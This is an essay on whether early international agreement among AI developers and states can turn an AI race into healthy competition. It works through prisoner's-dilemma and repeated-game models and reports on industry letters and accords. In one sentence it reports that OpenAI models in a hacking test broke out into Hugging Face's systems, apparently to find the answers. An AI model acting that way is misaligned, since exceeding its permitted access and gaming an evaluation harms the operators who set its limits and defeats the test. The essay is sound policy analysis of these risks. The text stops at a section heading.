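# Can early international coordination turn an AI race into healthy competition?

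## What the question asks: races, competition and early agreement

A small number of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete for customers, researchers and money. The United States and China compete over the same technology for wealth and military power. Many people who study this rivalry, and some who take part in it, worry that it rewards whoever is least careful. One proposed remedy is early international agreement on norms for building AI. Its supporters claim that if states and developers agree soon enough, they can keep competing and nobody will have a reason to cut safety to get ahead.

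In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Acting on the proposal is harder than endorsing it. Huamani and Chan (2026) list three obstacles in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press story: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and pushback from President Donald Trump.

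### Race and healthy competition

A race here means a rivalry in which being first matters so much that rivals give up safety for speed. Healthy competition is rivalry on quality, price and research in which nobody gains by falling below an accepted level of safety.

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model that writes software. Both plan six weeks of tests, including one that checks whether the model can help someone break into computer networks. In healthy competition, both run the full six weeks, and customers then choose between the models, one of which may be better and the other cheaper. Now suppose one developer hears that its rival is nearly ready and drops the network test to ship ten days sooner. The rival hears about this and drops its own test. They probably ship in the same order as before, slightly earlier, and neither knows whether its model can help someone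 break into a network.

The scenario is plausible. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that outside testers used to see companies hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they had only a few days to a few weeks for testing. He grants that better testing procedures explain part of the change but doubts that they explain all of it, since companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

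An earlier paper that Brundage co-wrote, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), makes the observation on which the whole claim rests. Companies that agree not to compete over how little they spend on safety can still compete as fiercely as before over research and development. All three authors were at OpenAI when they wrote it. Many industries already have arrangements like this. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market first, but they generally don't race to the bottom on testing. According to the paper, this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers have together raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. A minimum safety standard for AI would likewise set a level of testing, security and restraint that every rival accepts, and leave each free to do as it pleases above that level.

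The argument assumes that there is a race, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be one. Companies that arrive second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think that late movers often do better. The contest may also have no finish line, with companies competing indefinitely to stay slightly ahead. Askell and colleagues' analysis still applies in that case if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they present it as a study of the pessimistic cases, not a forecast. If speed turns out to bring little advantage, rivals have little reason to sacrifice safety for it, and there are fewer problems for an agreement to solve.

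### Why sensible rivals can end up somewhere none of them wants

The two developers who drop their tests are in a collective action problem, where all would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. In an invented example, a developer that keeps its tests earns 3 if its rival keeps them too and 0 if the rival drops them. A developer that drops its tests earns 4 if its rival keeps them and 1 if the rival also drops them. Each developer earns more by dropping its tests, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both drop them and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each.

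Suppose that customers avoid an untested model whenever a tested one is on sale, so that a developer that drops its tests alone earns 2 instead of 4. If a developer believes its rival will keep testing with probability p, keeping its own tests is worth 3p, and dropping them is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Keeping them is better when p exceeds one half, so a developer that was bound to cheat under the original payoffs will now cooperate if it trusts its rival enough. Askell and colleagues draw five conditions for cooperation from the general version of this comparison. They also warn that the comparison is too simple, because real companies cooperate by degrees, can underspend on safety without meaning to, and may disagree about whether somebody has broken the deal.

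Frontier developers have written a similar conditional promise into their own rules. Brundage pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in its safety policy that it might relax its safeguards if others relaxed theirs.

Some collective action problems are better left unsolved. In a price war, every airline on a route would earn more if all kept their fares up, but each undercuts the others and passengers benefit. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to keep prices up. Pollution has the same structure, but each factory that saves money by dumping its waste harms people who live downstream. Skipping safety tests looks much more like pollution than like a price war, since an AI system that helps somebody attack a power grid harms people who never bought it.

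This also means that an agreement among rivals isn't good in itself. Rivals can coordinate on testing, but they can also coordinate to fix prices, and a pact to slow down could work partly as a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics with a similar worry, that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already on top.

### What "early" can mean

People who call for early agreement may have any of three things in mind, and they don't all hold in December 2026.

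"Early" can mean before anyone knows who will lead. Askell and colleagues limited their 2019 analysis to contests in which "leadership is not yet entrenched". That still describes AI, but only loosely. A handful of American companies set the pace, and Trump insists that "we are leading China, and all others", but nobody knows whether the lead will last. Brundage expected other states to stay close behind by default, because frontier companies couldn't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. The parties already know their current positions, so an agreement now would be early only in the sense that they are unsure where they will finish.

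"Early" can also mean before anyone knows what the technology can do, and in that sense it is still very early for AI. Two forecasts in the same volume are incompatible. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Sarah Kreps put full artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields, 15 to 30 years off. But some of the dangers are no longer guesswork. In 2019 the example of caution was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a text generator. In 2026 OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke out of it and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in search of the answers. The technology site The Decoder describes the episode in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated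 research*. Negotiators now know much more than their predecessors did about AI's present harms, but not much more about how capable it could become.

"Early" can also mean before rules and interests have settled. In 2019, Askell and colleagues wrote that there was little regulation aimed at AI. Rules have multiplied since, but mostly within individual countries. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord on AI safety practices with six American companies, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. International rules are therefore still at an early stage, but commercial interests are more settled. Huamani and Chan report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading towards potentially record-breaking stock-market listings, although OpenAI has delayed its listing past 2026 while it works on safety.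 Companies with investors on that scale have a good deal more to lose from a slowdown than they had in 2019.

### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states

Companies race for revenue, talent and market share. States race for economic strength and military advantage, or because they fear somebody else will gain that advantage. Agreements between companies are easier to enforce, because a court can enforce a contract between two companies and a government can fine both of them. No authority has comparable power over states. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, treats this lack of a global enforcer as one of the main barriers to an AI treaty.

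Competition between companies and competition between countries reinforce each other. Companies can cite China when they ask for lighter rules, and governments can cite their companies' progress as proof that they must not fall behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives examples from the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a national argument for policies that would also benefit his company. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win the race. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended that the government fund a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

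The belief that states are racing may be partly self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and they want Washington to avoid provoking China. They argue that AI makes such provocation easy because rivals can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, which leaves each side free to imagine the worst. Kreps adds that private developers follow their own timetables, and that a company's misstep could set off an escalation between states that no government chose.

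*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, during which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts who rated "competitive dynamics", defined as an AI race among developers or "state-like actors" that leads to unsafe systems, gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" covered outcomes of very different severity, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, their estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops among the 24 risks in the study.

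The ten-point fall looks encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the experts had a domestic law or a treaty in mind. The study left the countermeasures vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones, and its definition lumps companies and states together. The distinction matters because companies bound by an agreement confined to the United States could each still say that a Chinese rival will carry on regardless. Governments could reach an agreement among themselves, but it would achieve nothing until their companies obeyed it.

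### From shared information to joint projects

Coordination means any arrangement in which rivals adjust their conduct to one another. It needn't involve a treaty or even a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two profit-seeking firms, both may hold back without any agreement if the risk of a shared disaster is high enough. Deliberate forms of coordination range roughly from weak to strong.

1. Shared information. Rivals tell one another about dangers, incidents or coming releases, and give up only some secrecy. Brundage suggests advance notice of major models, talks between safety teams and visits to one another's laboratories. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September 2026, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, while remaining one another's main competitors.

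2. Norms. Rivals state publicly what a responsible developer or government does. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 committed their many signatories to avoiding an arms race, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. A norm costs little to adopt and not much more to ignore.

3. Common testing. Rivals run the same tests, or test each other. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a binding agreement in September 2026 under which each could probe the other's commercial models for flaws, as Rai (2026) relates in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. It was not yet a completed deal.

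4. Agreed limits. Rivals accept a ceiling on what they build or how fast they build it. Whoever keeps to the ceiling loses ground if the others cheat, so verification, the means of checking that a party keeps its word, becomes essential. Brundage thinks that the supply of advanced chips gives inspectors somewhere to start, because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing.

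5. Joint projects. At full strength this means one global programme in place of competing ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers such a programme, which would let its members decide together how to divide effort between capability and safety. It would need perhaps unprecedented coordination among states, and could become powerful in comparison with any single member.

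A single global programme would end competition at the frontier, so it couldn't turn a race into healthy competition. Smaller joint projects, such as shared safety research, leave the race itself unchanged. The claim that early coordination can make competition healthy therefore depends mostly on norms and common testing, with agreed limits where those fail. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that tools to coordinate across the frontier did not yet exist. They didn't agree on what the tools should be. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design them voluntarily before the American government stepped in, while a Google signatory thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

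### Four views

Supporters of early agreement say that rivals who accept a minimum safety standard before a crisis can keep most of the benefits of competition while removing the main reason to cut corners. Sceptics reply that the agreement won't hold, because no authority can enforce it, nobody can reliably check compliance, and whoever honours it falls behind. Others want their own country securely ahead before it accepts any limits, because they fear a rival's victory more than the risks of haste. Some think early rules would do harm, either by protecting the leading companies or, as Kreps's argument suggests, by prolonging the uncertain years in which states are most likely to misjudge one another.

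## The case for agreeing early

In its supporters' terms, the argument for early agreement has four premises:

1. Rivalry makes developers spend less on safety than they themselves would like.
2. A standard that binds every rival removes the penalty for caution and leaves them free to compete on everything else.
3. Rivals can agree on such a standard more cheaply before their positions and investments harden.
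4. Early norms persist, and they build the trust that later, harder agreements need.

Someone could accept that rivalry erodes safety and that a common standard would help, and still think the standard can wait until people understand the technology better. The case for acting early depends on two further claims, one about how trust grows and the other that agreement gets harder to reach with time. The second has the least support. Askell and colleagues explained in detail why rivals might cut safety and what could stop them, and said something about how trust grows, but they never argued for the second claim.

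### Why a developer would spend less than it wants

A developer with no rivals would still spend money on safety, because customers, courts and regulators would press it to, as they do drug companies. Askell and colleagues think all three pressures are weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, any more than airline passengers can judge the software that flies the plane. The developer may also underestimate the danger, since neural networks are hard to interpret. Courts may find it hard to make the company pay for harm to outsiders, and it can't pay more than it owns, so once the damages exceed its assets, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra.

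When a company has rivals, finishing first may bring it patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. Once one company drops tests to gain time, the others follow, and in the worst case they keep cutting tests until winning is barely worth the effort. A company could even release a system it considers worse than no system if it expects a rival's to be worse still.

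The words "than they themselves would like" matter because if developers were content with the risks they ran, they would have no shared problem to solve, and only an outsider such as a government would have a reason to step in. Askell and colleagues believe that many companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. For most of the paper they assume that companies care only about profit, but they treat this as a worst case and warn that it can become true if people keep assuming it. Some developers do sound unhappy with the contest they are in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom that can make AI's risks more acute. But such statements are weak evidence of what developers want, and the argument is still theoretical. It gives a reason to expect that rivalry lowers safety, but doesn't measure by how much.

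### The two-player game

Askell and colleagues reduce the problem to a game between two developers. Each can cooperate, which means keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level, or defect, which means letting it drop. A developer can then end up with one of four payoffs:

- a, if both cooperate
- b, if it cooperates and its rival defects
- c, if it defects and its rival cooperates
- d, if both defect

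Let p be the chance, in the developer's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating pays when its expected payoff, on the left, is greater than that of defecting:

p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d

The paper's five conditions for cooperation come straight from the five letters.

- High trust (a high p): each developer is confident that the other will keep its safety work going.
- Shared upside (a high a): both do well if both are careful, for instance because customers come to trust AI products in general.
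- Low exposure (a b that isn't too bad): a developer that turns out to be the only careful one doesn't lose much.
- Low advantage (a low c): a developer that cheats on a careful rival doesn't gain much.
- Shared downside (a low d): both expect to suffer if everybody cuts corners.

An example with invented numbers shows how much each condition can matter. Let a be 8, b be 0, c be 10 and d be 3. Cooperating is then worth 8p, and defecting is worth 10p + 3(1−p), or 3 + 7p. Cooperating is the better choice only if p is greater than 3, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer that was certain its rival would cooperate (p = 1) would defect, because defecting would be worth 10 and cooperating 8.

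Suppose the developer's partners, which might be other companies, large customers or governments, agree to punish any developer that defects alone, for example by cancelling contracts or refusing to supply chips. If that cuts c from 10 to 6, defecting is worth 3 + 3p, and cooperating is the better choice once p is above 0.6. If the partners also help a developer that cooperates alone, say by sharing safety tools or giving it some business, and this raises b from 0 to 2, then cooperating is worth 2 + 6p and is the better choice once p is above one third.

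| Illustrative case | a | b | c | d | Cooperation pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctions and no help | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3 | Never |
| Sanctions on a lone cheat | 8 | 0 | 6 | 3 | p is above 0.6 |
| Sanctions, plus help for a lone cooperator | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | p is above one third |

Help without sanctions would not have made cooperating the better choice here. With b at 2 and c still at 10, cooperating is worth 2 + 6p and defecting 3 + 7p, so defecting is better whatever p is. Fear of a shared disaster can greatly reduce the trust needed for cooperation. If both developers think mutual carelessness would end badly enough to lower d from 3 to 2, then with the sanctions and the help in place, any trust at all is enough to make cooperating the better choice.

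This is why a binding standard is said to remove the penalty for caution. If the standard holds, no developer is left cooperating alone, and cheating no longer beats compliance. Each developer's payoff of 8 can still include whatever it earns from having a better or cheaper model. In early 2025, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (Data4SDGs) compared this to athletics, where rules stop trainers from injecting runners with harmful drugs, but the runners still race each other.

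An early agreement therefore helps only if its standard is binding. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes in which American industries policed themselves. Responsible Care, in the chemicals industry, has a weaker reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. AI companies are harder to regulate because they can generally relocate. A country that tightens its rules might only drive the work to a country with looser ones, which is the main reason to make the standard international.

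### Four ways to improve the odds

Askell and colleagues suggest four strategies for companies and others who want cooperation. They chose strategies that would help substantially with at least one of the five conditions and probably wouldn't do much harm to the rest.

Early coordination would begin by correcting false beliefs. A developer may think it can safely ignore the risks, or that its interests conflict with its rival's more than they do. Either mistake makes cheating look more attractive than it is. It also helps if rivals know they share a worry, which is harder to establish between countries with different languages and political cultures.

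Rivals could also work together on problems they have in common. Joint safety research, shared datasets and common benchmarks produce useful results, and they let each side see what the other is working on. Competition law, commercial secrecy and security concerns limit how much companies can cooperate.

A third strategy is to let outsiders see more of what developers do. Developers could explain their release decisions, admit visitors to their laboratories or pay people to find faults in their systems. Askell and colleagues want enough openness for others to see whether a company is keeping its word, but not complete openness, since some code is dangerous to publish and some data is private.

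Finally, others could reward developers for good behaviour and punish them for bad. They could praise or criticise developers, or choose to buy from careful ones. Legal penalties would be the strongest measure. The paper also suggests an incentive specific to AI, which is to give developers who meet the standard early access to the newest computing hardware.

In the worked example, cooperation was impossible because of c, the payoff for being the only one to cheat. According to the paper, openness and joint research might reduce the temptation to cheat somewhat. Penalties reduce it directly, but they are the hardest of these measures to arrange between countries.

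### How small agreements could lead to bigger ones

Real developers deal with each other repeatedly, which can make an agreement hold even under the original payoffs, where cheating always won in a single encounter. Suppose each developer cooperates until the other cheats, and never cooperates again after that. A cheat then gains 2 once (10 instead of 8) and loses 5 in every later round (3 instead of 8). If each round has a chance r of leading to another, the expected number of later rounds is r/(1−r). The expected loss from cheating outweighs the gain when 5r/(1−r) is more than 2, so the agreement can hold if the developers think r is above two sevenths, or about 29%.

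Askell and colleagues make the same point without the numbers and conclude that their one-round game is, if anything, too pessimistic. They add that when one company shows that it trusts another, the other has reason to trust it back. They therefore recommend that rivals open up to each other in small steps, because a company gains little by cheating at any one step and each step that goes well makes the next less frightening.

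Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues gave similar advice in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 meeting of AI safety researchers and policy experts. They wanted rivals to cooperate first on concrete questions where little was at stake, so that precedents and working arrangements would exist when the stakes were higher. They suggested shared benchmarks and teaching materials for safety research. They also wanted a standing group of experts and decision-makers who trusted one another and could coordinate quickly in an emergency.

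Trust can take years to build, which is a good reason to start well before anyone needs it. But trust can also break down. A broken promise, or an innocent act that looks like one, gives one side a reason to pull back, which gives the other a reason to pull back further. Askell and colleagues suggest that a willingness to forgive can stop an error from starting this cycle, but a failed early agreement could still leave rivals more suspicious than if they had never made one.

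The other weak point is the speed of AI progress. The threat of losing future cooperation deters only developers who expect to need it. If a developer believes its next system will put it permanently ahead, r is close to zero and the original temptation returns. Askell and colleagues concede in a footnote that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. People who expect AI to accelerate sharply soon tend to be the keenest on coordination, but if they are right about the acceleration, repeated dealings will do less to hold an agreement together.

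### "Pacing the Frontier"

Such people include many of the industry's own staff. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August, when the blogger Willison (2026) wrote about it.

The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but the signatories warn that AI could start to improve faster than people can understand or control it. Governments, companies and the public may then need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the means of slowing down together don't exist. The signatories therefore ask the American government to "support an international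 effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, without asking anyone to slow down now.

Senior leaders at the AI companies signed the letter, including Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Two non-profit organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder. Employees of Microsoft and of Mistral, a French developer, also signed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

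OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and offered to help with work led by the American government, according to the endorsement reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week before the letter. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A prisoner's dilemma is a game like the one in the first row of the table, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

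Several signatories described that game. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that individual companies and countries have an interest in pushing the accelerator all the way down, even if humanity would be better off otherwise. Such statements from well-informed people inside competing companies are good evidence that they feel this pressure. They are weaker evidence that rivalry lowers spending on safety, because the letter is about speed, and a company could in principle hurry and still test thoroughly.

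The remedy is different too. A minimum safety standard lets developers move as fast as they can while meeting it, but pacing would limit their speed, which is much of what they compete on. Companies under a pacing agreement could still compete on price, reliability and design, but they would have less room to compete than supporters of a common standard usually promise.

### Cooperation between states

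The employees asked Washington for international action, but researchers who study relations between states have argued more directly for cooperation with China. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, because both would suffer if either lost control of such a system. A race would take time and money away from safety research and encourage secrecy. It would also let the least cautious state decide for everyone, since one state could build a dangerous system even if all the others capable of building it judged it too risky.

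Rendall and colleagues' most practical proposal is joint research on AI safety, which they think might succeed even if treaties fail. States have a selfish reason to take part, since none gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States was safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't launch a missile. Similarly, a state that learned how to keep advanced AI under control would want its rivals to know how too. As a first step, Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing more Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

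Shared safety research avoids the worst of the cheating problem, because a state can give away a safety technique without slowing its own progress. But a large part of the problem remains. Although joint research makes caution easier, it doesn't oblige anyone to spend the extra months making a system safe, and the reward for finishing first is as large as before.

### Why now and not later?

Supporters give several reasons for acting early, and most of them don't show that agreement is cheaper before positions harden.

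One common reason for agreeing early is that the tools take time to build. Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the letter, wrote that nobody can reliably build such capabilities during a crisis, and that "preparing before a crisis is the prudent path". Danny Sawyer, the Google signatory who doubted that pacing would do more good than harm, signed anyway because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. thezvi said more bluntly that without groundwork in advance "it will be too late". This is sensible advice about preparation, and it would hold even if rivals found a deal just as hard to strike in 2030 as in 2026.

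Another reason to agree early is to insure against a danger that is still uncertain. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, identify three implicit claims in the employees' letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that the ability to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. None of these claims is about what the parties to an agreement would have to give up. Fist and Khan are unsure how much to believe the claims, and they recommend preparing now through measures that would have few drawbacks if the danger proved exaggerated.

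Some writers come close to the claim about cost. Duettmann and colleagues thought plans could lead to better outcomes if they were in place five to ten years before a struggle over AGI, but didn't say where that figure came from. If the companies are now as close to automating their research as the employees fear, that deadline may already have passed. Data4SDGs pointed to oil and social media as industries where early collaboration could have prevented later harm. Both did harm while global standards were missing, but we can't infer from this that early standards would have been easy to agree on or that the companies would have obeyed them.

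The best support for agreeing early comes from Rendall and colleagues. They see less secrecy around AI today than there was around nuclear weapons during the arms race, but they expect a full AI race to increase it. Secrecy makes it harder to cooperate on safety, so rivals who wait until they are racing will find cooperation more difficult. This is plausible, but it's a prediction, and they don't compare early agreements with late ones.

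In the game, whether waiting makes agreement harder depends on how it changes the payoffs. In the version with sanctions but no help, cooperating is the better choice once p is above 0.6. If a few years of investment leave each developer with more to gain from cheating, so that c rises from 6 to 7, the necessary trust rises to 0.75 and agreement becomes harder. But a bigger company also has more to lose if everybody is careless and something goes badly wrong. If this lowers d from 3 to 1 while c stays at 7, the necessary trust falls to 0.5, which makes agreement easier than it was before the wait. These numbers are also invented, and the logic of the game doesn't determine which way the real payoffs would move the threshold.

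Some advocates of cooperation want to leave part of the bargaining until late. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes that states agree in advance on a threshold, defined by technical benchmarks and confirmed by a panel of experts, that would mark the start of an AI-driven surge in technology. Once AI crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. States would thus settle the procedure early but leave most of the substance for later. MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough to head off a catastrophe but late enough for advanced AI to help with the deliberation.

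The analysis that supporters of early agreement rely on most also poses a problem for their case. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together, because cutting safety work slightly can then decide who wins. A company with a big lead has less reason to take that risk. The race is often close before anyone knows who will lead, so rivals may be most tempted to break an agreement in the same years when they find it easiest to sign one.

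## The case that rivals will not keep an early agreement

Rivals give up little at first when they sign an agreement before anyone knows who will lead. The agreement becomes harder to keep when one of them sees a chance to win. Sceptics expect a government in that position to break it. They also expect its rivals to foresee this, so nobody relies on the promise even while it is easy to keep. If the prize for being first is large and cheating is hard to see, even a sensible government that badly wants to avoid a disaster can end up racing.

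Disapproval probably won't stop a rival from breaking an early agreement. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) concludes that governance below the level of the state reduces some risks, but isn't enough when the reward for a harmful act outweighs "normative sanctions". Formal treaties carry more weight than norms, but states have broken treaties too.

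### RAND's race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) turn the argument into a small model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. In the model, two countries, such as the United States and China, are developing AGI, and exactly one will get there first. Each chooses its pace once, without knowing the other's choice. It can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less into reducing risk.

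Four quantities determine what each country should do:

- A is what AGI is worth to the country that develops it first.
- B is what AGI is worth to the other country, which adopts it later. The gap between A and B is the first-mover advantage.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace wins anyway when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It stands for catastrophes such as losing control of the AGI, new weapons of mass destruction, or a war between great powers.

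If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the baseline | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1−x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1−x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from one half to 1−x. The better odds raise its expected payoff by (0.5−x)(A−B), but accelerating also lowers it by c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If the gain is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where a country does best to keep to the baseline as long as its rival does too.

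In this model, if the rival is already accelerating, the country will bear c whatever it does, so however large c is, it may as well accelerate too and restore its even chance of winning. Two governments can therefore race even if both think a race would be catastrophic, because each expects the other to race.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is one quarter (all invented numbers). Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. An extra 25% chance of being first is worth a quarter of 60, or 15. The payoffs are as follows when c is 10 and when it is 20:

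| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates alone | 75 to the one that accelerates, 45 to the other | 65 to the one that accelerates, 35 to the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 50 each |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does (75 instead of 70, or 60 instead of 45), so both countries accelerate and end up with 60. When c is 20, a country that is sure its rival will keep to the baseline does the same (70 instead of 65), but a country that expects its rival to accelerate also accelerates (50 instead of 35).

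The payoffs also imply how much trust a country needs. Let p again be one country's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint. With c at 20, keeping to the baseline is worth 70p + 35(1−p), and accelerating is worth 65p + 50(1−p), so the baseline is better only if p is above 75%. In general, the threshold is 15/c, so fear of disaster reduces the trust needed, but never to zero. Trust of 50% is enough when c is 30, and 10% when c is 150.

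Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring speed until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. They don't estimate A, B or c, so their model can't be used to determine which of the two games the United States and China are in. Opinions about the prize differ enormously. Rendall and colleagues cite some writers who think that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, in which case A−B is huge and an early promise is worth very little. Others they cite think that spies would soon wipe out any lead, and then even a moderate fear of disaster could make restraint the better choice.

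### A race that lasts for years

Abraham and colleagues agree with supporters that repeated dealings can help, but argue that they don't if everyone knows which round is the last. Both sides will cheat in that round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The arrival of AGI ends the game too, but nobody knows when it will come. Abraham and colleagues therefore build a second version in which each round has a fixed chance of passing without AGI. This is the same as the earlier r, the chance that one round leads to another. After such a round, the countries collect returns on the AI they have so far: C each if both kept to the baseline, D each if both accelerated, and F for a country that accelerated alone. If each country responds to cheating by accelerating for good, the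 agreement holds when

c + (C−D)·r/(1−r) > (1−r)(0.5−x)(A−B) + r(F−D)

The left side is what a country loses by cheating. Cheating starts a permanent race, with its cost c, and forfeits whatever extra the two countries would have earned from steady progress. The right side is what the cheating country gains in the single round before its rival reacts: a better chance of being first if AGI arrives in that round, or some extra income if it doesn't.

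Suppose c is 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and the returns along the way are the same at either pace. The condition then simplifies to 10 > 15(1−r), which is true when r is above one third. Restraint could not last in the one-round game, but here it can if AGI has less than a two-thirds chance of arriving in any one round.

In practice, a round lasts as long as a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each year. If a country can hide its cheating for one year, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives, in one country or the other, before its rival reacts. The cheating country's better odds of being first are worth 15 if AGI arrives, so it gains 7.5 on average. That is less than the 10 it loses, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If it can hide its cheating for two years, the chance rises to 75% and the average gain to 11.25, which makes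 cheating worthwhile. The same agreement can therefore hold or fail depending on how quickly the countries can catch each other cheating.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which restraint lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance. In its main example, voluntary cooperation is possible for just under 19 months. However, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because most of the rival's progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as it gets closer. Keeping the agreement alone still puts the leader at a disadvantage, but it has more than six months to discover that its rival is still advancing and change course. Both figures depend on assumptions about how AI knowledge spreads, which nobody can measure well.

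Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. They assume that governments control their companies, share one view of the risks, and have the same amount to gain. Real governments may want different things. They cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building frontier models while China puts more effort into getting AI used. If so, being first may matter less to China than to the United States.

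The most important assumption is that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that c is 10 if one accelerates and 30 if both do. In the example, racing together is then worth only 40, while a country that holds back against a racing rival still gets 45, so it should hold back. Each country would still prefer to be the only one that races (75 instead of 70). This is the game of chicken, in which each player hopes that the other will swerve. Countries are no longer under pressure to copy a reckless rival, but an agreement still isn't safe, because the first country to commit to racing does best.

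### Why states refuse inspections

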